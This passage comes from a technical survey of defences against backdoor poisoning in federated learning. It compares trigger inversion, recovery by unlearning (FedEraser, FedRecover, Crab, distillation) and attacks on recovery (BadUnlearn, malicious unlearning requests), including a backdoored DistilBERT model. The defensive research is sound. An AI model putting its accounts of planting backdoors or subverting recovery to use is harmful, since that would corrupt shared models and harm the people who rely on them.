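The experiments used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The data differed across 100 clients, and 20 clients took part in each round. Between 20% and 40% of clients were malicious, and each of these poisoned 30% of its data with small pixel patches. In One-to-One attacks, one trigger leads to one class; in One-to-N attacks, several triggers lead to different classes; and in N-to-One attacks, several triggers must appear together. The table gives averages over all three attacks and three shares of malicious clients. FLTrust weights each update by how well it agrees with an update that the server computes on its own clean data.

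| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, GTSRB | Attack success, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| FLAME | 57.0% | 67.9% | 65.2% | 47.2% |
| FLTrust | 65.2% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 54.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.7% | 8.7% | 42.4% | 9.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 67.0% | 12.7% | 37.3% | 8.6% |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.9% | 4.0% | 91.2% | 3.9% |

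The paper's headline figures, attack success as low as 3.88% and clean accuracy above 91%, are both GTSRB averages. On CIFAR-10, the highest attack success was 5.08% and the lowest accuracy was 74.52%, both under N-to-One attacks. The paper's text gives an even lower accuracy, 68.96%, for one of the One-to-One tests, but its table lists 76.96%, and only the table's figure fits the published average.

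Fine-Pruning's collapse on GTSRB is plausible, since Wang, Yao and colleagues also saw it rapidly lower a traffic-sign model's performance. Its success against the backdoors is more surprising, because it barely weakened those in Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. The backdoors used to test SCRUB-FL were probably much easier to remove.

It's also unclear how much the generator contributes. Suppose a malicious client has 500 images spread evenly over ten classes, adds the trigger to 150 of them, and relabels those as the attacker's class. That class now has about 50 genuine images and 150 poisoned ones. Activation clustering flags the smaller group, so it flags the genuine images. The spectral test does too, because the genuine images lie about three times as far from the class average as the poisoned ones. This won't always happen, because class sizes vary between clients, but it should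 be common at a 30% poisoning rate with only one target class.

Honest clients add more ordinary images, because clustering splits every class in two and flags the smaller cluster. Their generators have the same weight in the average as the attackers' generators.

Wehbi and colleagues tested SCRUB-FL with each of its two detectors removed in turn. On CIFAR-10, average attack success was 5.8% without spectral signatures and 5.3% without clustering, compared with 4.0% with both. Accuracy fell by about seven points without spectral signatures and by less than one without clustering. They don't report a test without the generator, or one that replaces its output with random images. Such a test would show whether training on approximate triggers removes the backdoor or whether the server's fine-tuning on clean data does.

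### What SCRUB-FL assumes about attackers and reference data

SCRUB-FL assumes that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including the detection tests and generator training. The software runs on the client's device, though Wehbi and colleagues argue that the client can't see or influence which images it flags. But an attacker who can rewrite a model update before sending it, as model replacement requires, can also train the generator on clean images or send random weights.

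An attacker might use the repair to damage the model. The server averages the generators without filtering them, so a scaled-up generator could dominate the average, just as a scaled-up update can dominate the global model. If the attacker's generator produced ordinary stop signs, the server would train the model to be unsure about stop signs. The preservation loss would counteract this, but the 500 reference images cover 43 classes, which leaves only about 12 per class. The paper doesn't test attackers who interfere with the generators.

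The paper is also inconsistent about clean data. In one place it describes a defence "without any clean data at the server", but elsewhere it says only that SCRUB-FL doesn't need a large clean set. In the experiments, the server had 500 clean reference inputs "drawn from the test set". A real server has no benchmark test set, so it would need trusted examples from somewhere else, with the same problems of privacy and fit as in fine-tuning.

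It is unclear from the paper whether the test images used for the repair also counted towards the reported accuracy. These 500 images make up 5% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so even if the repaired model had memorised them all, this would add only about one percentage point. The more important advantage is that the reference images match the test data almost perfectly, which makes it easier to preserve accuracy.

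### FLIP: clients search for triggers in every round

Honest clients already have labelled images from the right task, so they can run trigger inversion themselves. In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), each honest client searches the global model it receives for triggers, stamps them on its own images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on both stamped and clean images. It then sends its update as usual.

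Searching every ordered pair of classes would be slow, since ten classes have 90 pairs and 43 classes have 1,806. So a client starts with one search per target class and uses the results to choose pairs. In the published version of the paper, it favours pairs that need a large change, but one passage in an earlier version says it favours pairs that need a small change. The client searches a pair in both directions if it has more than five images of each class, and otherwise only from the class it has.

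FLIP also rejects any input for which the finished model's highest class probability is below a threshold, 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the dataset. The earlier version of the paper reports what each part achieved when four of the ten clients in every round were attackers:

| Defence | MNIST: accuracy / attack success | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy / attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
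| None | 98.7% / 100.0% | 80.4% / 100.0% | 77.8% / 84.7% |
| Threshold only | 96.9% / 51.8% | 79.7% / 98.5% | 72.9% / 83.1% |
| Trigger training only | 97.2% / 22.4% | 78.8% / 30.7% | 75.3% / 52.5% |
| Both | 96.6% / 1.9% | 73.0% / 17.7% | 71.3% / 22.9% |

On CIFAR-10, training on reconstructed triggers alone left a backdoor that worked more than half the time. Adding the threshold roughly halved the backdoor's success rate by withholding some predictions, without changing the model.

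Zhang and colleagues' own results contradict their statement that all existing defences failed against this attack. Krum cut attack success on MNIST to 0.1% with 97.6% accuracy, better than FLIP on both measures. On CIFAR-10 it reduced attack success to 18.8%, but accuracy fell to 40.3%.

They also tested attackers who run the same inversion and add the reconstructed triggers to their poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the attack success rate to 14.0%, so they consider the attack ineffective. But it also lowered clean accuracy from 71.3% to 60.1%, which would suit an attacker who wants to damage the model.

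FLIP's theoretical guarantee covers one honest and one malicious client training a logistic regression model. If the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one, the model's loss on triggered inputs is at least as high with FLIP as without it. The guarantee doesn't quantify the remaining attack success rate, and calculating how close the reconstruction must be requires the real trigger.

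### Client-side patching: one repair at the end

Molina-Coronado (2024), in *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, also has clients search for triggers in every round, but they keep the results to themselves until training ends. They then fine-tune the global model on images stamped with those triggers and given their original labels. Attackers therefore don't see a patched model during training and can't adapt to it. To save time, a client searches for only the most likely target for each class. (The search loss includes a term for accuracy on clean images, but that term doesn't depend on the trigger or the target, so it has no effect on the choice.)

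The tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 40% malicious clients. When clients' data differed, patching reduced model replacement's success on MNIST from 99.1% to 6.4% and the split-trigger attack's from 99.2% to 4.2%. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.4 points, respectively. The claim in the paper's conclusion that attack success stayed below 3% is therefore wrong for MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, attack success was at most 0.4%. Molina-Coronado doesn't explain whether the server merges the patched copies or each client keeps its own. If the server merges them, attackers can contribute unpatched copies.

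FLIP and client-side patching only partly count as post-aggregation repair. In FLIP, clients look for backdoors in a merged model, but the server then aggregates their corrections with the attackers' updates to form the next global model. FLIP's threshold doesn't change the model. Client-side patching changes the model after the last aggregation, but merging the patched copies would be another aggregation. SCRUB-FL fits the definition better because it gathers information during training but corrects the model on the server afterwards.

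### Why natural features are harder to reconstruct

All three methods have been tested only on artificial patterns, but an attacker can also use a natural feature as the trigger, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with green cars. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) calls this kind of backdoor semantic. A green car can appear anywhere in a picture, at any size and from any angle, so no single mask and pattern can describe it. The basic search also looks for one change that works on images of every class, whereas this backdoor may work only on cars, and adding green pixels to a picture of a frog doesn't produce a green car.

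The preference for small masks is also an obstacle because a trigger such as an image style can change almost every pixel, as Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They tested earlier inversion methods on ten clean models and ten whose trigger slightly warped the whole image. On traffic signs, these methods classified between 50% and 75% of the models correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

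Their own method, FeatureRE, got 90% right. It trains a small network to transform images and looks for transformations that push certain internal features towards the same values on every image. It then reverses the sign of these features, much as FLAIN reverses weights. But FeatureRE requires the transformed image to stay close to the original, so it is better suited to triggers that slightly warp an image than to those that add a car.

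*UNICORN* (2023) also searches for a transformation of the input under which the trigger becomes small. *InverTune* (2025) is designed to reconstruct changes to a whole image in models such as CLIP. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) trains a model to ignore a distribution of triggers, but the operator has to choose that distribution. None of the three was designed for federated learning.

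SCRUB-FL may have an advantage here because its clients look for unusual images instead of small patches. Green cars labelled as birds might form their own cluster among the birds, and a generator could learn to draw them. But the forgetting loss would make the model uncertain about green cars. To make it recognise them as cars again, the server would need correctly labelled pictures of green cars, and the repair includes no step that looks for them.

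## Rebuilding the model from stored training history

If a server has identified the clients that planted a backdoor and has kept every client's updates, it can repair the model even if the trigger is unknown. It can go back to the start of training, leave the attackers out and rebuild the model using the stored updates. The standard for this repair is retraining from scratch, in which the remaining clients train a new model. Retraining removes everything the identified attackers contributed, but the remaining clients have to repeat all their work. Rebuilding aims for almost the same model with a fraction of that work.

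Attackers have usually damaged the global model by the time the server identifies them. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that detectors need many updates from a client before they can flag it with confidence. The server usually doesn't know when the attack began either, so it can't return to the last clean model.

This repair is a form of federated unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen clients or data from a federated model without full retraining. Much of the research responds to privacy laws that let people have their data erased, but *MMT* (2026), which presents two algorithms for completely removing a client's influence, also mentions malicious clients. A client who leaves for privacy reasons can help with the removal. In Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues' *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?* (2022), the departing client trains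 the model to do badly on that client's data while keeping it close to a reference model built from the other clients' models. The remaining clients then train the result for a few rounds. This method needs no stored history, but a server can't rely on an attacker to do the departing client's training honestly.

### Why deleting the attacker's updates fails

The obvious shortcut is to subtract the attacker's stored updates from the finished model. Suppose one honest client and one attacker train a model with a single weight $w$, starting at 0. The server averages their gradients, multiplies the average by a step size of 0.5 and subtracts the result from $w$. The honest client's gradient is $w - 1$, which pulls $w$ towards 1. The attacker always sends −9, which pushes $w$ up.

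| Round | Weight before | Honest gradient | Attacker's gradient | Average | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −9 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −9 | −3.75 | 4.375 |

The attacker raised the weight by 2.25 in each round, or 4.5 in total. Subtracting 4.5 from the final weight of 4.375 gives −0.125. But if the honest client had trained alone, the weight would have gone from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75.

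The error comes from the honest gradient in the second round. The client sent 1.5 to lower the weight, which the attacker had pushed up to 2.5. Without the attacker, the weight would have been 0.5 and the client would have sent −0.5 to raise it. Subtraction removes the attacker's push but keeps the honest client's reaction to it. Replaying only the honest gradients, at full weight, has the same problem and takes the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25.

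Neural networks fail in the same way. When Cao and colleagues rebuilt poisoned models from the honest clients' stored updates alone, the rebuilt models performed close to random guessing. Wang, Ma and colleagues repeated this on MNIST in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) and got a test error of 90% after an untargeted attack and 85% to 89% after a backdoor attack. The backdoor's success rate was zero, presumably because the model could hardly classify any images correctly.

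### FedEraser: new directions, old lengths

One way to correct the stored updates is to have the remaining clients train briefly on the model as the server rebuilds it. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, call their version of this FedEraser. During the original training, the server keeps the clients' updates at regular intervals, for example from every second round. When it later removes a client, it starts again from the initial model. It can replay the first stored round unchanged, because the removed client had not yet influenced the model on which the others trained. For each later stored round, the remaining clients do a short stretch of training on the rebuilt model. If $U$ is a client's stored update and $\hat U$ its new one, the server uses

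$$\tilde U = \|U\|\,\frac{\hat U}{\|\hat U\|}$$

which has the length of the old update and the direction of the new one.

FedEraser does half the usual local training in half the rounds, so it should be four times as fast as retraining. In tests with 20 clients on four datasets, it was between 3.4 and 4.8 times as fast, and its test accuracy differed from that of retraining by an average of 0.61 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56.2% accuracy, compared with 40.8% for replaying the stored updates without new training.

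Reusing the stored lengths is risky after a poisoning attack, though. In the second round of the one-weight example, the honest client's new gradient is −0.5, but the stored one has length 1.5. FedEraser would use −1.5 and move the weight from 0.5 to 1.25, past the correct value of 0.75. The stored gradient is too long because the client was counteracting the attacker. In the third round, the stored length grows to 3.375, and the weight would drop to about −0.44. Liu, Ma and colleagues mention poisoning as a reason to use FedEraser, but in their experiments they removed ordinary clients, who probably changed the lengths of other clients' updates much less.

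### FedRecover: estimating the missing gradients

FedRecover corrects both length and direction, and in most rounds it does so without the clients' help. During the original training, the server stores the global model $\bar w_t$ of every round and the gradient $\bar g_t^i$ that each client $i$ computed on it. To rebuild the model, it starts again from the same initial weights and leaves out the detected attackers. In round $t$ the rebuilt model is $\hat w_t$, and the server estimates what client $i$ would have sent for it:

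$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

The estimate is the old update plus a correction for the difference between the two models. $H_t^i$ is the client's Hessian, the curvature matrix that also appears in FL-WBC. The equation is exact for any loss with a smooth enough gradient if $H_t^i$ is the average Hessian along the straight line from the old model to the rebuilt one.

In the one-weight example, the honest gradient $w - 1$ rises by 1 whenever the weight rises by 1, so the Hessian is 1. The original and rebuilt runs both start at 0, so the first stored gradient, −1, is still correct and moves the rebuilt weight to 0.5. In the second round, the stored gradient is 1.5 and the original weight was 2.5. The estimate is 1.5 + 1 × (0.5 − 2.5) = −0.5, which is the gradient the client would have sent at a weight of 0.5. The rebuilt weight becomes 0.75, the same as with honest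 training alone.

A real server can't compute the Hessian because it has none of the clients' data. The matrix would also be huge, with a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Cao and colleagues therefore use L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that approximates the product of the Hessian and a vector without storing the matrix. The approximation uses a few earlier rounds in which the client computed an exact gradient on the rebuilt model. For each of these rounds, the server has the difference between the rebuilt and original models and the resulting difference in the client's gradient.

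With a single weight, one round of exact gradients is enough to calculate the Hessian. Suppose the honest client computes an exact gradient of −0.5 at a weight of 0.5 in round 2 of the rebuild and sends it to the server. The server had stored a gradient of 1.5 at a weight of 2.5 for that round. The new weight and gradient are each 2 lower than the stored ones, so the Hessian is 2/2 = 1. In round 3, the original weight was 4.375 and the stored gradient 3.375, while the rebuilt weight is 0.75. The estimated gradient is 3.375 + 1 × (0.75 − 4.375) = −0.25, which is again exact.

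L-BFGS starts with the same curvature estimate in every direction and corrects it using the recorded differences. FedRecover keeps only two such differences per client by default, so in a large network the curvature in most directions remains a guess.

A wrong Hessian causes a larger error the further apart the two models are. If the server in the example used a Hessian of 0.8 in every round, its third-round estimate would be wrong by a fifth of the distance between the models, and that distance keeps growing. As training continued, the poisoned weight would approach 10 and the rebuilt weight would approach −1.25, while honest training would settle at 1.

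### When the clients still have to help

FedRecover limits this drift by asking the remaining clients for exact gradients in some rounds. All of them compute exact gradients during a warm-up, which lasts 20 rounds by default, so that L-BFGS has recent differences to work from. After the warm-up, they do so in every tenth round, which makes that round's step accurate and replaces the outdated differences.

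The server also requests the exact gradient from a client if any entry of that client's estimated gradient exceeds a threshold in magnitude. Cao and colleagues call this abnormality fixing. They set the threshold so that at most one in a million entries of the remaining clients' gradients exceeded it in any round of the original training. The last five rounds, called final tuning, use only exact gradients because there would be no later rounds to correct a bad estimate.

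Over 2,000 rounds, this schedule requires 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 exact gradients from each client, about 11% of the number needed for retraining. Abnormality fixing adds a few more. Cao and colleagues removed the steps one at a time in tests on models subjected to an untargeted attack, using MNIST and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes.

| Version of FedRecover | Test error, MNIST | Client cost saved, MNIST | Test error, Purchase | Client cost saved, Purchase |
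|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 7% | 88% | 13% | 86% |
| No final tuning | 9% | 88% | 18% | 86% |
| No abnormality fixing | 26% | 89% | 14% | 88% |
| No periodic correction | 37% | 93% | 35% | 97% |

The server also needs the estimates. When it used only the scheduled exact rounds and skipped the others, the test error on MNIST was between 52% and 67%, depending on the aggregation rule.

### The error bound and its assumptions

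Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the rebuilt model $\hat w_t$ can be from the model $w_t$ that retraining would produce by the same round:

$$\|\hat w_t - w_t\| \le q^t\,\|\hat w_0 - w_0\| + \frac{1 - q^t}{1 - q}\,\eta M, \qquad q = \sqrt{1 - \eta\mu}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M$ is the largest error in any estimated gradient, and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The first term is zero if both runs start from the same weights. The second term grows towards $\eta M/(1-q)$, which is close to $2M/\mu$ when the learning rate is small. So the rebuilt model approaches the retrained one if the estimates are exact, and otherwise it can stay some distance away no matter how long training lasts.

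In the example with a Hessian of 0.8, the error in the estimated gradient grows to 2.25. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, the bound on the final distance is about 3.8, while the actual distance, from −1.25 to 1, is 2.25.

The proof assumes that the server uses plain weighted averaging and no abnormality fixing, that it has detected every attacker, and that some finite $M$ limits the estimation error. It also assumes the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction. Neural networks don't meet this condition. The flat directions that FL-WBC targets have almost no curvature, and the bound grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches zero. Cao and colleagues say the assumptions may not hold for neural networks, for which they rely on experiments.

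They also conclude that the bound shrinks exponentially as clients do more work. But they derive this for $M = 0$, where the estimates are already perfect and the server wouldn't need exact gradients from the clients.

### How close FedRecover comes to retraining

In the main MNIST test, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor with a patch of white pixels. The server used Trimmed-mean, an aggregation rule that discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. The attack success rate was 1.00 before the repair. FedRecover and retraining both reduced it to 0.01, and both had a test error of 0.07, which is high for MNIST. FedRecover required an average of 88% less work from the clients than retraining.

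The results were similar on three other datasets, with other aggregation rules and after untargeted attacks. When clients' data differed more, FedRecover saved less after an untargeted attack, because more of its estimates exceeded the threshold and the server had to request exact gradients from clients.

Cao and colleagues also compared FedRecover with fine-tuning on the server. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean images to match FedRecover on MNIST, and its test error was much higher when the mix of classes in those images differed from the clients' data. The researchers fine-tuned with the same low learning rate as in the original training, so the comparison doesn't show how well super-fine-tuning would have worked.

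Retraining can also save communication if clients do more local training per round. With 50 batches per round instead of one, it needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation on the clients' devices.

### When the server removes the wrong clients

All of this depends on the list of attackers. Cao and colleagues tested lists that missed up to half of the attackers or wrongly included up to half of the honest clients. After an untargeted attack, FedRecover's test error stayed almost the same as that of retraining with the same list, except with FedAvg when the list missed 40% or more of the attackers. The amount of work FedRecover saved hardly changed.

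Cao and colleagues attribute this robustness to the small number of rounds in which missed attackers can send new updates. But the server also estimates these attackers' gradients, starting from the stored corrupt gradients that they originally sent, so an accurate estimate reproduces the attack. In the one-weight example, the attacker sends −9 whatever the weight is, so its Hessian is zero and the estimate is also −9.

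In a test of adaptive attackers, those who escaped detection scaled up their updates to compensate for the attackers the server had removed. The backdoor's success rate stayed low, but the server used Trimmed-mean, which discards extreme values in every round, so the aggregation rule may explain much of the robustness.

Removing an honest client by mistake may also do more harm than the average error reflects. For example, if the server removes the only hospital with scans of a rare disease, neither FedRecover nor retraining can recover what that hospital contributed.

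### Crab: storing less and starting later

FedRecover keeps every update and starts again from the beginning. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) propose a method called Crab in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. They argue that recovery needs neither the full history nor a full restart, because some rounds change the model much more than others and an attack may have done little damage in the first few rounds.

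During training, Crab divides the rounds into windows, each of which ends when the loss has fallen by 10%. Within each window, the server selects the 60% of rounds in which the model's predictions changed most. From each selected round, it stores the 70% of client updates that were closest in direction to the combined update. It therefore stores about 42% of all client updates.

Once the server has identified the attackers, it adds up how much they changed the combined update over the stored rounds. It then returns to the latest stored model for which this total is at most 30% of the honest clients' accumulated influence. From there it proceeds as in FedEraser, taking the direction of each update from the clients' new updates and its length from the stored ones.

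Jiang and colleagues tested Crab with 20 clients and 40 rounds of training. When half the clients planted a backdoor, accuracy on MNIST fell to 46.7%. Crab restored it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining, and cut the attack success rate to about 10%, roughly the rate for a clean model. With few attackers, Crab could start from round 5, 6 or 7, but when half the clients were attackers it had to go back to round 2 or 3.

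Crab was more accurate than FedRecover in these tests, and each of its rounds took less time. On MNIST, a round took 0.68 seconds with Crab, 1.47 with retraining and 2.67 with FedRecover, which needs time to compute its estimates. On CIFAR-10, Crab was only slightly faster than retraining, at 11.64 seconds per round against 12.14. Forty rounds may be too short a test for FedRecover, which Cao and colleagues ran for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, with a warm-up of 20.

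The selection rule can favor attackers when they dominate the combined update. In the second round of the one-weight example, the attacker's gradient is −9, the honest client's is 1.5 and the combined gradient is −3.75. Only the attacker's gradient has the same direction as the combined one, so a server that kept just one of the two would keep the attacker's. If the server instead discards all of an attacker's updates, it calculates that the attacker had no influence. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacker did little harm. But direction alone doesn't establish that, since a backdoor update can differ in direction from the honest ones and still change the model.

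Jiang and colleagues describe the recovery as "certified" because they prove a bound on the distance between Crab's model and a retrained one. In the proof, however, both models start from the stored model that Crab returned to. If that model already contains part of a backdoor, so does the "retrained" model in the comparison. The proof also adds up how far each model can move from this starting point, so the bound grows with the number of rounds and doesn't show that the two models end up close together.

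### Attacks during the recovery

Attackers can also target the recovery itself. In some rounds, FedRecover uses exact gradients from the remaining clients, and any malicious clients among them can send corrupt ones. Wang, Ma and colleagues exploit this step in an attack called BadUnlearn. The malicious clients behave honestly during the original training, so the server has no reason to remove them, and then steer the rebuilt model back towards the poisoned one during recovery.

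They tested this on MNIST with 100 clients. The server had detected and removed 20 attackers, and a fifth of the 80 remaining clients then attacked the recovery. The table shows the test error after an untargeted attack during the original training.

| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no new attack | FedRecover, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard-Dist, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard-Dir, BadUnlearn |
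|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 23% | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 11% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed-mean | 20% | 15% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

BadUnlearn raised FedRecover's error to about that of the poisoned model, whereas an ordinary untargeted attack during the recovery raised it by four points at most. Under FedAvg, BadUnlearn also restored a backdoor almost completely, to a 98% success rate. Under the other two aggregation rules, there was no effective backdoor to restore, because it had worked only 1% of the time to begin with.

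UnlearnGuard, the defence in the same paper, estimates gradients as FedRecover does but uses a different test to decide when to accept them. In the first version, UnlearnGuard-Dist, the server compares each estimate with the same client's stored gradients from the last few rounds. It accepts the estimate if its distance from every stored gradient is no greater than the largest distance between any two of them. Otherwise, it requests an exact gradient from the client. The second version, UnlearnGuard-Dir, compares directions and rescales accepted estimates to the median length of the stored gradients.

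Both versions of UnlearnGuard withstood BadUnlearn, but it isn't clear why. They check the server's estimates and not the gradients that clients send during the recovery, so a malicious client can still send false gradients whenever the server requests them. The simplest explanation is that the server requests them less often, since UnlearnGuard has no periodic correction. It may also help that the server's estimates for clients who were honest in the original training are based on honest records. Attackers whom the server missed in the original training are harder to defend against, because their stored gradients are corrupt and an estimate that resembles those gradients passes the check.

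The published direction test also has an error. It accepts an estimate if the estimate's highest cosine similarity to the stored gradients is no greater than the highest similarity among the stored gradients. This sets an upper limit on similarity, although the test is meant to reject estimates that are too different. The formula also allows a stored gradient to be compared with itself, which gives a similarity of 1, so every estimate passes.

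Wang, Ma and colleagues' theorem doesn't support their claim that UnlearnGuard is "provably robust" against BadUnlearn. The theorem gives the same bound as Cao and colleagues' and assumes that the server detected all malicious clients during the original training, so that every remaining client is honest. BadUnlearn requires malicious clients among those who remain, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The evidence for UnlearnGuard's robustness is therefore limited to experiments on a single dataset.

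### Malicious requests to be forgotten

Privacy laws let clients ask for their data to be removed. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that misuses this right. A malicious client sends removal requests designed to remove more from the model than the influence of the data in question, so that the model misclassifies a chosen person or image. The paper's example is a bank that wants a competitor's customer to get a low credit rating from a model that both banks helped to train.

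Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 80% with malicious unlearning requests covering only 0.3% of the data. They tested the attack on FedEraser and on KNOT, another unlearning method, with four aggregation rules. When clients had similar data, the average success rate was 84% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it fell to 49% when clients' data differed. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the attack.

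As a defence, they propose that the server scale down unusually large gradients during unlearning, because malicious clients sent larger gradients in the early rounds. This defence has the usual weaknesses of a filter. A server that rebuilds its model only after detecting attackers doesn't have to accept unlearning requests. But Cao and colleagues also suggest using FedRecover for honest clients who want to leave, and a server that did so would have to decide which requests to trust.

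### The cost of keeping the records

The server must store one update per client per round. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million clients who each take part in 100 rounds would produce about 100 terabytes of records for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Their experiments needed up to 200 gigabytes. For a language model with seven billion weights, a full update takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, although clients often train a much smaller set of added weights.

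Crab reduces the storage by a little more than half. *QuickDrop*, by Dhasade, Ding and colleagues, instead has each client condense its data into a small synthetic dataset for later unlearning. Later methods such as FAUN correct the finished model directly rather than replaying its training.

Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than storage. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal*, warn that someone with access to individual updates can sometimes reconstruct the images or text used to compute them. Cao and colleagues argue that an intruder who controls the server during training sees the updates anyway, so storing them adds a risk only if the intrusion comes later. But this is true only if the server receives updates in the clear, and keeping records for FedRecover means giving up secure aggregation from the start. Removal can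 also leak information. *DRAUN* (2026) describes how a malicious server can use the updates clients send during unlearning to reconstruct the data they asked it to remove.

Liu, Ye and colleagues try to keep the records private by splitting them between two servers. To store the number 4, a client might send 9 to one server and −5 to the other. Neither part reveals anything about the number on its own, but together the servers can calculate with the hidden values. The method, called Starfish, follows FedRecover's approach with fewer rounds and simpler checks. It protects the clients' data only if the two servers don't share what they hold and everyone follows the protocol.

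Liu, Ye and colleagues tested the two-server method on a small MNIST network with 20 clients and 40 rounds of training. The servers needed more than six hours and exchanged about 3.6 terabytes of data over a fast local network. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, with the same number of clients and rounds, retraining took 1.47 seconds per round, or about a minute in total. Those clients were simulated on fast hardware, and real phones would take much longer. Liu, Ye and colleagues consider their method's overhead reasonable, but for a model this small, retraining from scratch would probably still keep the updates private with fewer resources.

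## Correcting the finished model when the attackers are known

FedEraser, FedRecover and Crab all go back to an earlier model and repeat part of the training. The server can instead start from the poisoned model and try to remove the attackers' influence directly. This takes less work, but as the one-weight example shows, subtracting an attacker's updates leaves in the model the changes that honest clients made in response. The direct methods therefore need some further training to repair the damage caused by the removal.

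### Subtraction followed by distillation

Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a repair that runs entirely on the server. If $m$ clients take part in every round with equal weight, and $\Delta_t^a$ is the attacker's update in round $t$, the server first computes

$$w' = w_{\text{end}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_t \Delta_t^a$$

where $w_{\text{end}}$ is the finished model. This treats the attacker as a client who took part in every round and sent zeros. Averaging over the other $m-1$ clients might seem more natural, but with ten clients it would enlarge every past change to the model by 11%, and the errors along with it.

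The server needs to store only a running total for each client. For the million clients in Cao and colleagues' estimate, this would reduce the records from about 100 terabytes to about one terabyte. Like the other repairs that use stored updates, this method doesn't work with standard secure aggregation.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues argue that subtracting the attacker's updates is guaranteed to remove the backdoor, since only those updates put it there. That is true of the first round, but they don't account for how honest clients react to the backdoor in later rounds.

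The next step is knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Here the poisoned model is the teacher and the damaged model $w'$ is the student. The server runs unlabelled examples through both and trains the student to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = T^2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{softmax}(z/T)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z'/T)\big)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the teacher's and student's scores for each class, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the temperature $T$ evens these out. Suppose the teacher scores a picture 6 for "truck", 3 for "car" and 0 for "frog". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95%, 5% and almost nothing. At a temperature of 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student also learns that this truck looks more like a car than a frog. One such example carries more information than a label would.

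The poisoned model can be a safe teacher because it behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. If no distillation example contains the trigger, the teacher's outputs don't link the trigger to the attacker's answer. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses the same principle for centrally trained models and adds that even pictures from outside the model's classes can be useful for distillation.

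The tests used ten clients with similar data, one of which attacked from the first round. The server's set of unlabelled examples came from the same dataset and was the same size as one client's set.

| Task and network | Measure | Poisoned model | After subtraction | After distillation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Clean accuracy | 98.9% | 93.6% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
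| MNIST, small network | Attack success | 98.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG9 | Clean accuracy | 92.1% | 25.9% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG9 | Attack success | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Clean accuracy | 84.1% | 32.9% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Attack success | 96.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | Clean accuracy | 99.7% | 11.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
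| Traffic signs, AlexNet | Attack success | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | Clean accuracy | 92.4% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 92.4% |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | Attack success | 100% | 5.6% | 7.5% | 8.9% |

For the three larger image networks, the zeros after subtraction are little evidence that the backdoor was removed, because the networks could hardly classify anything by then. The results after distillation are better evidence, since the networks regained accuracy without the backdoor returning.

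Both subtraction and distillation contribute. When the honest clients just kept training the poisoned model, the backdoor still worked 76% to 100% of the time. Distillation into a randomly initialized network also mostly removed the backdoor, and would need no list of attackers, but it reached only 78.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with VGG16. The student that started from the subtracted model reached 84.8%, so the subtracted model evidently still held much useful knowledge despite its 32.9% accuracy.

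On CIFAR-10, the same paper reports that this repair lowered attack success by 94 points, compared with 55 for an earlier method by the same lead author that used weight limits and votes on what to prune. The comparison somewhat favors subtraction, because the pruning method isn't given the attacker's identity.

### When the old model passes on the backdoor

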